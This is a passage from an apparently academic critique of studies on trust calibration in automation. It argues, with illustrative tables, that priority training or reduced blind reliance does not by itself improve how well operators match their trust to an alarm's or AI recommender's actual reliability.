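The model leaves out how people notice the alarm's behaviour. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) proposes that people judge a system's trustworthiness accurately when the system provides relevant cues and they detect and use them. In the simulator, the lights and gauges provide the same cues at both levels of task load. A harder tracking task could therefore make these judgements less accurate only by reducing participants' ability to notice the cues or make sense of them.

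### Whether training could prevent misuse and disuse

Even strong evidence for an effect of priority would not support Sato and colleagues' suggestion that priority training could prevent misuse and disuse. An instruction that stops task load from changing trust makes trust steadier, but steady trust can still consistently fail to match what the automation can do.

In this invented example, 70% of warnings are true, and the numbers are operators' estimates.

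| Instruction | Low task load | High task load | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 65% | 5 points |
| Put tracking first | 60% | 60% | 10 points |

The instruction removes the effect of load and doubles the error. It could equally have brought both estimates to 70%, and the 2022 trust scores cannot be used to distinguish between these outcomes.

Steady trust would also be a disadvantage if the alarm's reliability changed with task load. For example, rough air might make an aircraft harder to steer and also shake the engine sensors, causing more false alarms. A pilot whose trust stayed the same would then overtrust the alarm when the flying was hardest.

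Misuse and disuse are also behaviours, and the experiment gave participants little opportunity for either. To test the training claim, researchers would have to let operators choose whether to use the automation, then count how often they used it when it was right and when it was wrong.

Training people to check what an AI system tells them is a more direct way to improve calibration than instructing them to put tracking first, which gives them no information about the automation. In a 2024 dissertation, Alami reports that training, including real-time training based on the AI's explanations, improved performance and trust calibration and reduced blind reliance. Explanations can help people judge a particular recommendation.

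People who rely less blindly on automation are not necessarily better calibrated, because they may have become more suspicious of everything. Suppose an AI system gives 100 recommendations on two-option decisions, and 70 are correct.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 80% | 69 |
| After training that improves checking | 90% | 40% | 81 |
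| After training that makes people suspicious | 50% | 40% | 53 |

Both kinds of training halve the share of wrong advice that people accept, but only better checking improves their decisions. Alami's finding that performance improved is therefore important, because blind reliance can fall with or without better checking.

Checking also takes time, and the drone operators in Alami and colleagues' experiment verified fewer alerts as their workload increased. Trainers would need to test whether people still use the skill when busy. Alami proposes that AI systems adapt to the operator's workload and the task's priority, which might keep checking manageable.

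Ranes and colleagues likewise suggest that workload-sensitive prompts could improve the calibration of reliance. Such prompts may well increase the use of automation at busy times, but to improve calibration they would also have to make people use good automation more than poor automation.
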